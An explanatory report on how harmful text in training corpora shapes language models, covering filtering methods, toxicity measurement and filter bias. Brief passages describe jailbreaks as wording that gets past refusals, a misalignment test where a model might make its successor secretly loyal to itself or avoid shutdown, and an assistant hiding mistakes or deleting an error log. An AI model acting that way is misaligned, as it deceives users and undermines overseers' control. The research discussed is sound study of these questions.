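# How harmful content in training text shapes language models, and whether filtering or tagging changes the result

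## What does it mean for training text to shape a model's behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Developers train it by running it over a very large body of text, called a corpus, and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions of what comes next. They do not write rules for its answers. Much of the corpus comes from the web, so it includes insults, threats, pornography, accounts of crimes and stories in which people treat each other badly. Researchers run experiments to find out whether this material affects the finished model, and whether developers do better to delete it, rewrite it or label it.

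### Next-token prediction

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It does this by minimising the sum over all positions t of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t. The formula has no term for truth or decency, so predicting the next word of an insult well lowers the sum in the same way as doing so for a recipe.

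Learning to predict text takes more than a shallow skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why with three examples. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the first line of a worked solution, a model needs some procedure for long multiplication to predict the rest reliably. To predict the next move in varied chess games, it needs the rules of chess. The third example is a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model tested in the paper had David write a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending, the model needs some representation of what David wants and of what a person in his position might do. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

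The same training objective teaches a model both facts and patterns of behaviour. A forum argument about vaccines contains claims about vaccines and patterns in how people reply to insults, and a model that predicts such threads well has learned both. From harmful text, it can learn how abusers talk, how their victims answer, and whether the narrator or other people in the thread treat the abuse as normal. Learning these patterns doesn't mean the model will behave like an abuser. A model that predicts crime novels well can continue both the murderer's lines and the detective's. Which character's patterns of behaviour, if either, affect its replies to a student who wants help with homework depends on the prompt and on later training.

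### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages before post-training. Pretraining, the first and largest, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining kept the same prediction objective but used 100 billion tokens of selected text, richer in mathematics, code and question answering. The third stage taught the model to handle long documents, using another 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size. The result is a base model, which is a model that has not yet had post-training.

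The term "midtraining" is looser than the others. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the former and more than the latter. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers mostly use this stage to strengthen particular skills, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. Midtraining matters here because developers can use it to test a change in the data with far less training than pretraining requires. In Olmo 3, it used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining.

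A base model continues documents. To get an answer from it, a person has to write a document that an answer is likely to follow, such as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. Post-training makes the model take the assistant's role reliably. Olmo 3's post-training had three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts.

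Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Researchers and companies other than the original developer also fine-tune finished assistants on their own data. There is far less harmful text in fine-tuning than in pretraining, but it may make up most of the dataset, and it comes last in training.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think of post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate. If they are right, the model learns these characters during pretraining, and unpleasant ones could leave traces in the character that users interact with. They are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that assistants may become less persona-like as post-training grows longer and more intensive, as it did during 2025. The account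 is useful for forming hypotheses about the effects of harmful text, but it can't establish whether they are true.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"The model behaves badly" can mean that it produces harmful text, such as a slur or a threat when it continues a forum thread. It can also mean that the model treats harmful conduct as acceptable. For example, a woman writes that her partner checks her phone and forbids her to see friends, and the model's reply describes this as devotion. Or it can mean that the model acts harmfully as an assistant, for example by helping someone commit fraud or hiding its mistakes from the user.

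A model can show one of these outcomes without the others. A base model that continues a racist pamphlet in the same style has produced harmful text, but it has also predicted well, and the continuation is little evidence of what advice the same network would give after post-training. The reply about the controlling partner may be polite, in which case a classifier for abusive language would miss it. An assistant can delete an error log without writing anything rude or expressing an opinion on ethics. An experiment that measures one of these outcomes therefore gives, at best, indirect evidence about the other two.

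A model's propensities, or what it tends to do, are also distinct from its knowledge, or what it can tell or explain. A model may know in detail how a controlling partner isolates someone and use that knowledge only to help readers notice the signs. Another may know very little about the subject and still excuse the behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish facts about AI systems from expectations about how AI systems behave, and they designed their test questions to measure the expectations without requiring advanced capabilities. A developer who removes training text to change a propensity may also remove knowledge that users need.

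### Depiction and endorsement

Texts can depict the same act but differ in whether they endorse it. For example, a survivor's memoir of a sexual assault describes what happened, perhaps graphically, and the years that followed. A crime report about the same assault gives the place, the charge and the sentence. Neither endorses the assault. A story endorses it by presenting it as the start of a romance, in which the victim falls in love with her attacker and the narrator approves.

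The difference is hard to detect from vocabulary. The memoir may well be the most explicit of the three texts, while the story may contain no word on a profanity list, so a filter based on such a list could delete the memoir and keep the story. A model trained to predict these texts could learn from the memoir that an assault is followed by fear and a long recovery, and from the story that it is followed by affection.

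Linguists and philosophers draw a related distinction between using an expression and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to automatic moderation, where a system that misses the difference will censor people who quote abuse to oppose it. The paper also notes that speakers can misuse the distinction by presenting what they actually mean as a mere mention. So a disapproving sentence at the top of a document doesn't prove that the writer disapproves of what follows.

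### How researchers measure harm

A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text abusive or offensive. For years the usual source was Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Perspective's documentation, which a user reproduced on GitHub, describes it as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. On that reading, a score of 0.9 means that a reader would very probably find the comment toxic, but it doesn't measure how toxic the comment is.

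It is doubtful that Perspective's scores can even be read as probabilities. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike in any real corpus. The classifier also scores short texts without their context, so it tends to mark counterspeech as hateful. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of text openings, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

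Hartmann and colleagues also describe a circularity in which developers have used Perspective to filter training corpora and researchers have used it to score the resulting models. When the same classifier is used for both, the scores can't expose its mistakes. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements. A difference in toxicity between two models scored at the same time in the same study is still informative, but a comparison of raw scores from studies years apart is much weaker evidence.

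Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies, so lower is safer. Researchers collect a set of requests, often disguise them with a "jailbreak" (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), and have a human or automatic judge mark each reply as a success or failure for the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the judge measures success accurately. A study that draws many replies to each request and grades only the most promising one measures a different quantity from a study that draws only one reply and grades it.

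The measured success rate of an attack depends on which evaluator judges the outputs. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators on the same outputs. For one jailbreak method, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the evaluators disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable. Part of the problem is that complying with a request is not the same as causing harm. In one of their examples, a model told to write fake news produced a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. An evaluator that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack.

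A base model has not been trained to refuse chat requests, so it needs a somewhat different test. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduces one in which the model completes a text instead of replying in a conversation.

The misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model chooses the action its developers would not want. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 such scenarios with the help of another language model, each offering two actions. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always has some appeal, such as more resources or an escape from shutdown. The researchers put each question in eight formats, covering both orders of the answers, because models are sensitive to wording and position. A model that picked at random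 would score 50%. Choosing an option on a questionnaire is different from sabotaging a real project, so the rate is evidence only of a propensity under test conditions.

### Four things to do with a harmful document

A developer can keep, remove, rewrite or tag a harmful document. By default, developers keep whatever their filters miss, which may be a lot. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple filters that target particular web addresses or explicit profanity and remove a small amount of harmful text. Some developers remove more. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" material from the whole pretraining corpus.

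Maini and colleagues worry that removing harmful text also discards information, and their project also rewrites and tags such text. One page in their data contained little more than the caption of a postcard showing the lynching of Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. A language model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and why it happened. The new version adds the moral context that the page lacked, but the portion they print leaves out the place and the year.

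When developers tag a passage, they leave its wording unchanged and insert a token or short label that marks it as potentially unsafe. They hope the model will learn to associate such content with the label and not with ordinary text. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) groups tagging with the addition of safe examples under "augmentation", and contrasts it with filtering. A developer can combine the methods by removing the worst documents and tagging the doubtful ones. Removal, rewriting and tagging all depend on finding the document first, so a classifier that confuses depiction with endorsement will cause errors in all three.

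### What a causal claim requires

If a model writes a misogynistic reply after training on a corpus that contains misogynistic posts, the cause may be those posts, other training text, or post-training. Inspecting the corpus isn't enough to determine which. Comparing two publicly released models doesn't help much either, because they usually differ in size, design, data and post-training at once.

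To show that certain training text causes a behaviour, researchers need to compare models trained the same way except for that text. Tice and colleagues, for example, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data. For one model, they first removed material about AI, which made up 9.3% of the data. They replaced it with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus so that this model would not get less training than the others, and later gave every model the same post-training. The filtered model still saw more repetition, but this difference is small compared with the differences between commercial models.

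Each of those runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor common in AI training. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use, that is roughly $40,000 per model. The largest Olmo 3 model occupied 1,024 H100s for 56 days, which cost $2.75 million at the same rate. A comparison requires paying for every version of the model, so most controlled experiments use small models.

Ettinger and colleagues, who made many of their data decisions using small test models, warn that such models can perform at chance on some tasks and that small differences in score are hard to tell from noise. If a change in the data makes no visible difference, the text may have no effect, or the model may be too weak to show one. A clear effect is better evidence, but applying it to a model many times larger is still an extrapolation. Researchers can save money by starting from one existing base model and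 varying only the midtraining or fine-tuning data. This supports a causal claim about that later stage, but doesn't show what the same text would have done in pretraining.

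## What harmful text do training corpora contain, and how do filters find it?

Every experiment on harmful training text depends on deciding which documents are harmful. A web corpus has hundreds of millions of documents or more, so people can read only a tiny sample, and software has to label the rest. A published figure for the harmful share of a corpus is therefore the share that one tool flagged as harmful at one setting, and different tools give very different figures.

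Precision and recall measure how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of marked documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the tool marks. A filter with low precision throws away harmless text, and one with low recall leaves harmful text in the corpus.

### The first audits

Much of the text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new collection of web pages roughly every month. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched for hate speech in a random 1% of the files from the late 2020 release, about 5.8 million pages. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, a simpler statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful terms flagged 6.38%.

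These figures are close, but the tools found different things. The word list picked up racial slurs, while the simpler classifier also found debates about racial supremacy. Many of the neural network's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's figure also depends heavily on the cut-off. Luccioni and Viviano counted only pages with at least three listed terms. A minimum of one term would have raised the share to 17.78%, and a minimum of ten would have lowered it to 1.16%. For sexual content they used only a word list, which found at least one term on 2.36% of pages and ten or more on 0.73%.

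*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which was filtered from a single Common Crawl release. One filtering rule deleted every document that contained any word on a public list of obscene words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The paper compared C4 with a version made without this rule and found that the rule had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but that those documents held 21% of the tokens. Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word, so the rule removes them more often.

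Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary to see what the blocklist had removed. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers advised against using such lists to build web corpora.

### Safe, topical and toxic pages

A yes-or-no label can't separate a page that depicts harm from one that endorses it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, therefore used three labels. A safe page has nothing to do with the harms on their list, a topical page discusses one of them neutrally or critically, and a toxic page promotes one or contains explicitly harmful material. They applied these labels in five categories:

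- hate and violence;
- ideological harm, which includes misinformation, conspiracy theories and bias;
- sexual content;
- illegal activities;
- self-inflicted harm, such as suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse.

For example, a BBC Earth article about why some people believe the Earth is flat and an IBM page explaining ethical hacking are labelled topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is labelled toxic. The toxic label covers more than endorsement, since it includes pornography and instructions that may express no opinion. Applying it can also require a political judgement. One example of toxic ideological content is a Reddit thread that asks an abusive question about conservatives.

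Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (a newer filtered corpus made from Common Crawl). The table gives the percentage of pages with each label. A page can fall into several categories, so the category percentages don't add up to the total.

| Category | Common Crawl, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, toxic | C4, topical | FineWeb, toxic | FineWeb, topical |
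|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Ideological | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Illegal | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

Toxic sexual content is much rarer in C4 than in raw Common Crawl, as one would expect from C4's obscene-word filter, but toxic hate and violence is no rarer. FineWeb has almost as much toxic text in total as raw Common Crawl, though the mix differs. In both filtered corpora, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one, so a filter that can't tell them apart would mostly delete topical pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute this ratio partly to general quality filters, which remove shopping sites and leave a larger share of news, health and law.

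The share of Common Crawl rated toxic for hate and violence, 0.2%, is at most a twentieth of the hate-speech figures from 2021. The web may have changed since then, but the definition changed too. The earlier tools looked for hateful language, whereas GPT-4o judged whether a page promoted hatred. Neither figure is the true share of hateful text on the web, and readers can't interpret a corpus audit's figure without knowing the definition behind it.

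All three of Mendu's samples are in English. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) audited Chinese text in 11 open corpora and six Common Crawl releases from 2021 to 2026. Scanning corpora this large in full takes a lot of computation, so they used token statistics from samples. They found what they call pollution in much of the text, though some corpora had far more than others. Its content shifted over the years, and they describe it as often implicit. A fixed list of forbidden words would work poorly on text that changes quickly and avoids plain terms.

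### Lists of words and addresses

A word-list filter compares each document with a list of words and removes the document, or just the sentence, if it finds enough matches. This is fast, and anyone can check why a document was rejected. But the filter doesn't account for how a word is used. The word "sex" appears in medical pages about sexually transmitted infections and in parliamentary debates on same-sex marriage.

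In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) checked which entries in two such lists most often matched sentences naming real people. For the list behind C4, the top five included "sex", "porn" and "dick", which is also a man's name. For a list drawn from Hatebase, a database of hateful terms, the top five included "slave", which appears in any history of slavery, and "married to", which appears in many biographies.

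Developers can also filter pages by address instead of by wording, dropping or labeling every page whose domain or web address is on a list. A common choice is the UT1 list, which schools use to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, built up from both human and automatic contributions. The section includes several social networks and other sites that host users' posts, because some of those posts are pornographic.

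A filter that removes everything from such a site also removes posts in which its users describe abuse or help each other recover from it. It also misses pornographic stories on unlisted domains. *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a corpus for minority languages, uses the UT1 list only to label pages and lets people who use the corpus decide whether to remove them, mainly because the list produces false positives.

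### Perplexity scores

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is exp(L/N), where L is the model's total next-token loss on the text. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. In the usual perplexity filter, developers train a small model on clean text such as Wikipedia, calculate the perplexity of every web page under that model, and remove the pages that score highest.

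Perplexity filtering removes text that is unlike Wikipedia, which isn't the same as harmful text. Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three equal groups by perplexity. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 0.42% of the group most like clean text and 3.11% of the group least like it, so the method did reduce pornography. But the neural network marked nearly the same share of both groups as hate speech, 5.77% of the most similar and 5.66% of the least similar. A racist essay in fluent, well-punctuated prose may be easy for a model trained on Wikipedia to predict, while the filter could remove a survivor's account just because it is written in the informal style of a forum.

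Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, reversed the method by training the small model on pornographic and other adult pages and treating low perplexity as a sign of harm. At three thresholds, their filter marked between 0.49% and 1.01% of a gigabyte of web text as harmful. It separated adult from harmless pages with an F1 score of up to 99% (F1 combines precision and recall).

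But that test was fairly easy, since the harmless examples came from sources like Wikipedia and company emails. Sex-education pages or court reports of rape would be a harder test because they share vocabulary with the adult pages. The training pages came from OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus whose adult label is based on the UT1 list. The model therefore learned what text on the listed sites looks like, which is of little use for finding hate speech or self-harm advice.

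### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier on examples that people or another model have labelled as harmful or harmless. The classifier then scores each new document, and developers remove or tag those that score above a threshold they choose. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Classifiers can fail badly on text that differs from their training examples. Jansen and colleagues trained several on tweets labelled for hate speech and cyberbullying, and one reached an F1 of 91% on other tweets. When they ran it on a gigabyte of OSCAR web text, it marked 78.7% as harmful, while OSCAR's own adult label covered only 23 documents. They called the results from the tweet classifiers unrealistic. A classifier they trained on web pages instead still marked 65.4%.

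Many classifiers were built for comments of a sentence or two, so long documents pose another difficulty. Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective on whole web pages by splitting each page into 500-character pieces and giving the page the score of its worst piece. A long news report can then fail because of one quoted insult, even if the surrounding text condemns it. On their test pages, Perspective's precision was 0.80 but its recall was only 0.51. Its developers had trained it mainly on insults and similar abuse, so it missed much of the content involving misinformation, illegal activity and self-harm.

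### Language-model judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that reads a document along with written instructions and returns a label. The instructions can describe the difference between discussing and promoting something, and developers can change them without collecting new training data. Mendu and colleagues wrote a labelling prompt with definitions, worked examples and a request to reason step by step, and refined it over several rounds with GPT-4o. Two specialists independently labelled 491 web pages to test the prompt.

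For the toxic label overall, the judge had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. When other models were given the same prompt, recall fell to 0.55 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek's R1.

Running a large model on every page of a corpus would be expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used about 250,000 of GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier with only 149 million parameters. The table gives both models' results for the toxic label.

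| Category | Judge, precision | Judge, recall | HarmFormer, precision | HarmFormer, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any toxic content | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores for the judge, GPT-4o, measure its agreement with human specialists, while HarmFormer's measure its agreement with GPT-4o, whose labels it was trained on. HarmFormer's slightly higher scores in the table therefore don't show that it is more accurate. If GPT-4o mislabels a kind of page and HarmFormer learns to do the same, HarmFormer's score goes up. On a separate public test set of short texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer's precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.84, both lower than the judge's.

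HarmFormer and the large language model judge were much better at finding toxic sexual content than toxic hate. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which relay a hateful statement or a violent act without justifying it. The judge also confused these pages, and it often misclassified news about hatred even though its instructions were designed to separate discussion from promotion. Only 12 toxic pages in the human-labelled set concerned self-inflicted harm, so a few more could change the judge's figures for that category considerably.

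### Why a good filter can have low precision

Because harmful documents are rare, a classifier that makes few errors on a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags in a real corpus. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 0.5% of a corpus of one million documents is harmful, and that a filter removes 95% of the harmful documents (its recall) and 2% of the harmless ones. It removes 4,750 of the 5,000 harmful documents and 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 4,750 / 24,650, or about 19%, so about four in five of the documents it removes are harmless.

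In general, if p is the harmful share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The same filter would have a precision of 96% on a test set in which a third of the documents were harmful. To reach 90% precision on the original corpus, its developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.05%. An auditor who counted the documents this filter marked in the original corpus would estimate that 2.5% of them were harmful, five times the true share.

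GPT-4o's labels had a precision of 0.87 on the 491 test pages, but this may not hold for a random sample of web pages. Up to a third of the test pages were toxic, far more than on the web, which makes high precision easier to achieve. Many of the remaining pages were topical, which has the opposite effect because such pages are harder to classify than a typical web page.

Real classifiers can do much worse than the invented one. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added moral reflections to pretraining documents. To choose the documents, they used Maini and colleagues' safety classifier, which rates text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). It rated 77.4% of the documents they tested from the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus as safe and 4.7% at 3 or above, including 1.0% as severe.

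They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, re-rate 975 of the documents that the classifier had labeled severe. Claude rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign (0 or 1). Typical false positives included domain ownership records, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets, and source code. If the sample is representative, about three in every 10,000 documents in the corpus are in the classifier's top class and would also be rated severe by Claude.

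The comparison ratings came from Claude, not from people, and the two models may use the scale differently. Claude also lowered 85% of the ratings of 3 and 98% of the ratings of 4, which would be consistent with a stricter standard for high ratings. But the classifier gave its highest harm rating to a domain record and a piece of code, and a difference in strictness doesn't explain those mistakes. The check covered only documents that the classifier had rated 3 or higher, so it doesn't estimate how much harmful text the classifier missed by rating it lower.

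Minder and colleagues accepted the low precision because a false positive only added an unnecessary comment to a harmless document. A developer who deletes everything above the threshold would lose that document. Small classifiers still have the advantage of needing less compute. Scoring 1.15 trillion tokens took about 579 hours of GPU time, whereas having a language model write short reflections on 51 million documents took about 13,000 hours.

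### Whose text the filters remove

Filters make more mistakes on some varieties of English than on others. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues studied the word list used to filter C4, using a model trained on tweets to assign each document to a variety of English. The list had removed 42% of the documents assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English. The assignments are rough because the model was trained on tweets, not web pages, but the gap is large.

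They also found that the list was more likely to remove documents mentioning sexual orientations than documents mentioning racial and ethnic groups. When they read a sample of the removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was text the list was meant to catch, but the rest included discussions of marriage and dating.

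Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether newer filters have similar effects. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release. Software found mentions of people by name in these pages and linked them to Wikidata, a public database, to establish each person's gender and origin. An average sample contained about 128,000 such mentions.

The researchers divided the people into Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. The post-colonial groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed. The table gives the percentages.

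| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 17.2 |
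| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1 | 33.4 | 44.6 | 42.6 |

Each of the two word lists and three classifiers removed a larger share of mentions for a group of women than for any other group, though for Perspective the difference is too small to mean much. The FastText classifier and profanity-check each removed three to four times as large a share of mentions for Western women as for Western men.

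Women lose more coverage partly because the filters remove pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions disappeared, the most frequent occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most frequent before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily a bad thing. Their counts don't separate harmful sentences from harmless ones removed by mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how much of women's greater loss is error. It also covers only people with a Wikidata entry, which excludes posts about "my sister" or "Nigerian women", and men and Westerners are overrepresented in the data.

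The last two filters in the table keep pages that resemble a collection of good text, without checking for harm. One uses Wikipedia as the collection, and the other uses OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. In this test, both filters raised the share of sentences that the word lists or classifiers had marked as harmful, although developers sometimes expect quality filters to remove toxic text. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the marked ones. The OpenWebText version kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the marked ones.

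Classifiers can disagree about which text is harmful. The FastText classifier marked 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check marked only 35.8% of them. A developer who replaces one classifier with the other changes which people and subjects disappear from the corpus, even if both remove about the same amount of text. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on filtered corpora to work less well on text by and about minorities, but they didn't train models to test this.

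### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely find out which filter a commercial developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models and their datasets, up to around the start of 2025. They found no description of filtering pretraining data for harmful content for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mixtral and several other models. The developers may have filtered the data without describing it in their reports.

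Other reports mention filtering only in general terms. Google's report on Gemini refers to filtering based on the company's own policies, and its report on Gemma mentions rules and classifiers that reduce unsafe text. Nobody else can estimate what such a filter removed without knowing the classifier and its threshold. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, several teams published both their filters and the filtered data after criticism of large web corpora around 2021, but later reports became vaguer as developers relied more on post-training to make models safe.

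Some developers still publish the details. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models for 35 European languages, lists the 20 Common Crawl releases the developers used and names the program that processed them. That program uses perplexity to score documents for harmful content. Minder and colleagues could check a classifier on the Olmo 3 data only because that data is open.

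When the data is public, others can also search it for particular material. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text search index for the training data of Apertus, an open multilingual model. The researchers searched it for slurs and other abusive terms from a lexicon in English, French, German and Italian. They reported the number of matches instead of the share of the corpus, because earlier research suggests that what a model memorises depends on how often a text appears in its training data. If so, a small percentage can still matter in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The researchers can't publish the lexicon under its licence, so anyone who wants to repeat the search has to apply for access.

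## Does more toxic pretraining text make a model more toxic?

Several experiments since 2020 have found that base models generally write more toxic text when their pretraining data contains more of it. It is less clear whether the finished assistant is also more toxic, because developers usually correct a base model before releasing it. In a 2025 experiment, adding posts from an abusive forum to the pretraining data made models more toxic at first but easier to correct. After correction, they were less toxic than models trained without those posts.

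### Toxic output before correction

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test that many later studies use. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four bands of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. The main measure below is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

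For non-toxic prompts, this share ranged from 44% to 60% across five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. A prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic, so the share of all continuations that were toxic could be much lower. Perspective was also less reliable on text written by models. The researchers' judgements agreed with it on 88% of a sample of human-written documents but on only 80% of a sample written by GPT-2.

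Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of harmless prompts. That share was 23% after further training on non-toxic documents and 77% after further training on toxic ones.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on differently filtered versions of C4. Stricter filtering gave less toxic models. With no extra filtering, 44% of harmless prompts led to a toxic continuation. That share fell to 28% when they removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 20% with a cut-off of 0.1, and 17% with a cut-off of 0.05. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents.

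That filter also made the model worse at predicting text, especially toxic text. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on those that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering does more damage to a model's handling of text by and about minorities, as Dodge and colleagues had expected. The loss rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English.

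Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. But for the most strongly treated models, they judged most of the continuations with high Perspective scores to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". So when toxicity is low, the automatic score partly measures the classifier's mistakes.

### What filtering does to detection

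A model that rarely writes abuse may also be bad at recognising it, which matters if a platform wants to use it for moderation. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They took a version of C4 without the usual obscene-word filter and filtered it at five Perspective toxicity thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model to detect toxic language and to answer questions.

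The table shows the average percentage change compared with a model trained on the whole corpus. A negative number is an improvement for toxic output but a loss of ability for the other two measures.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
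| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

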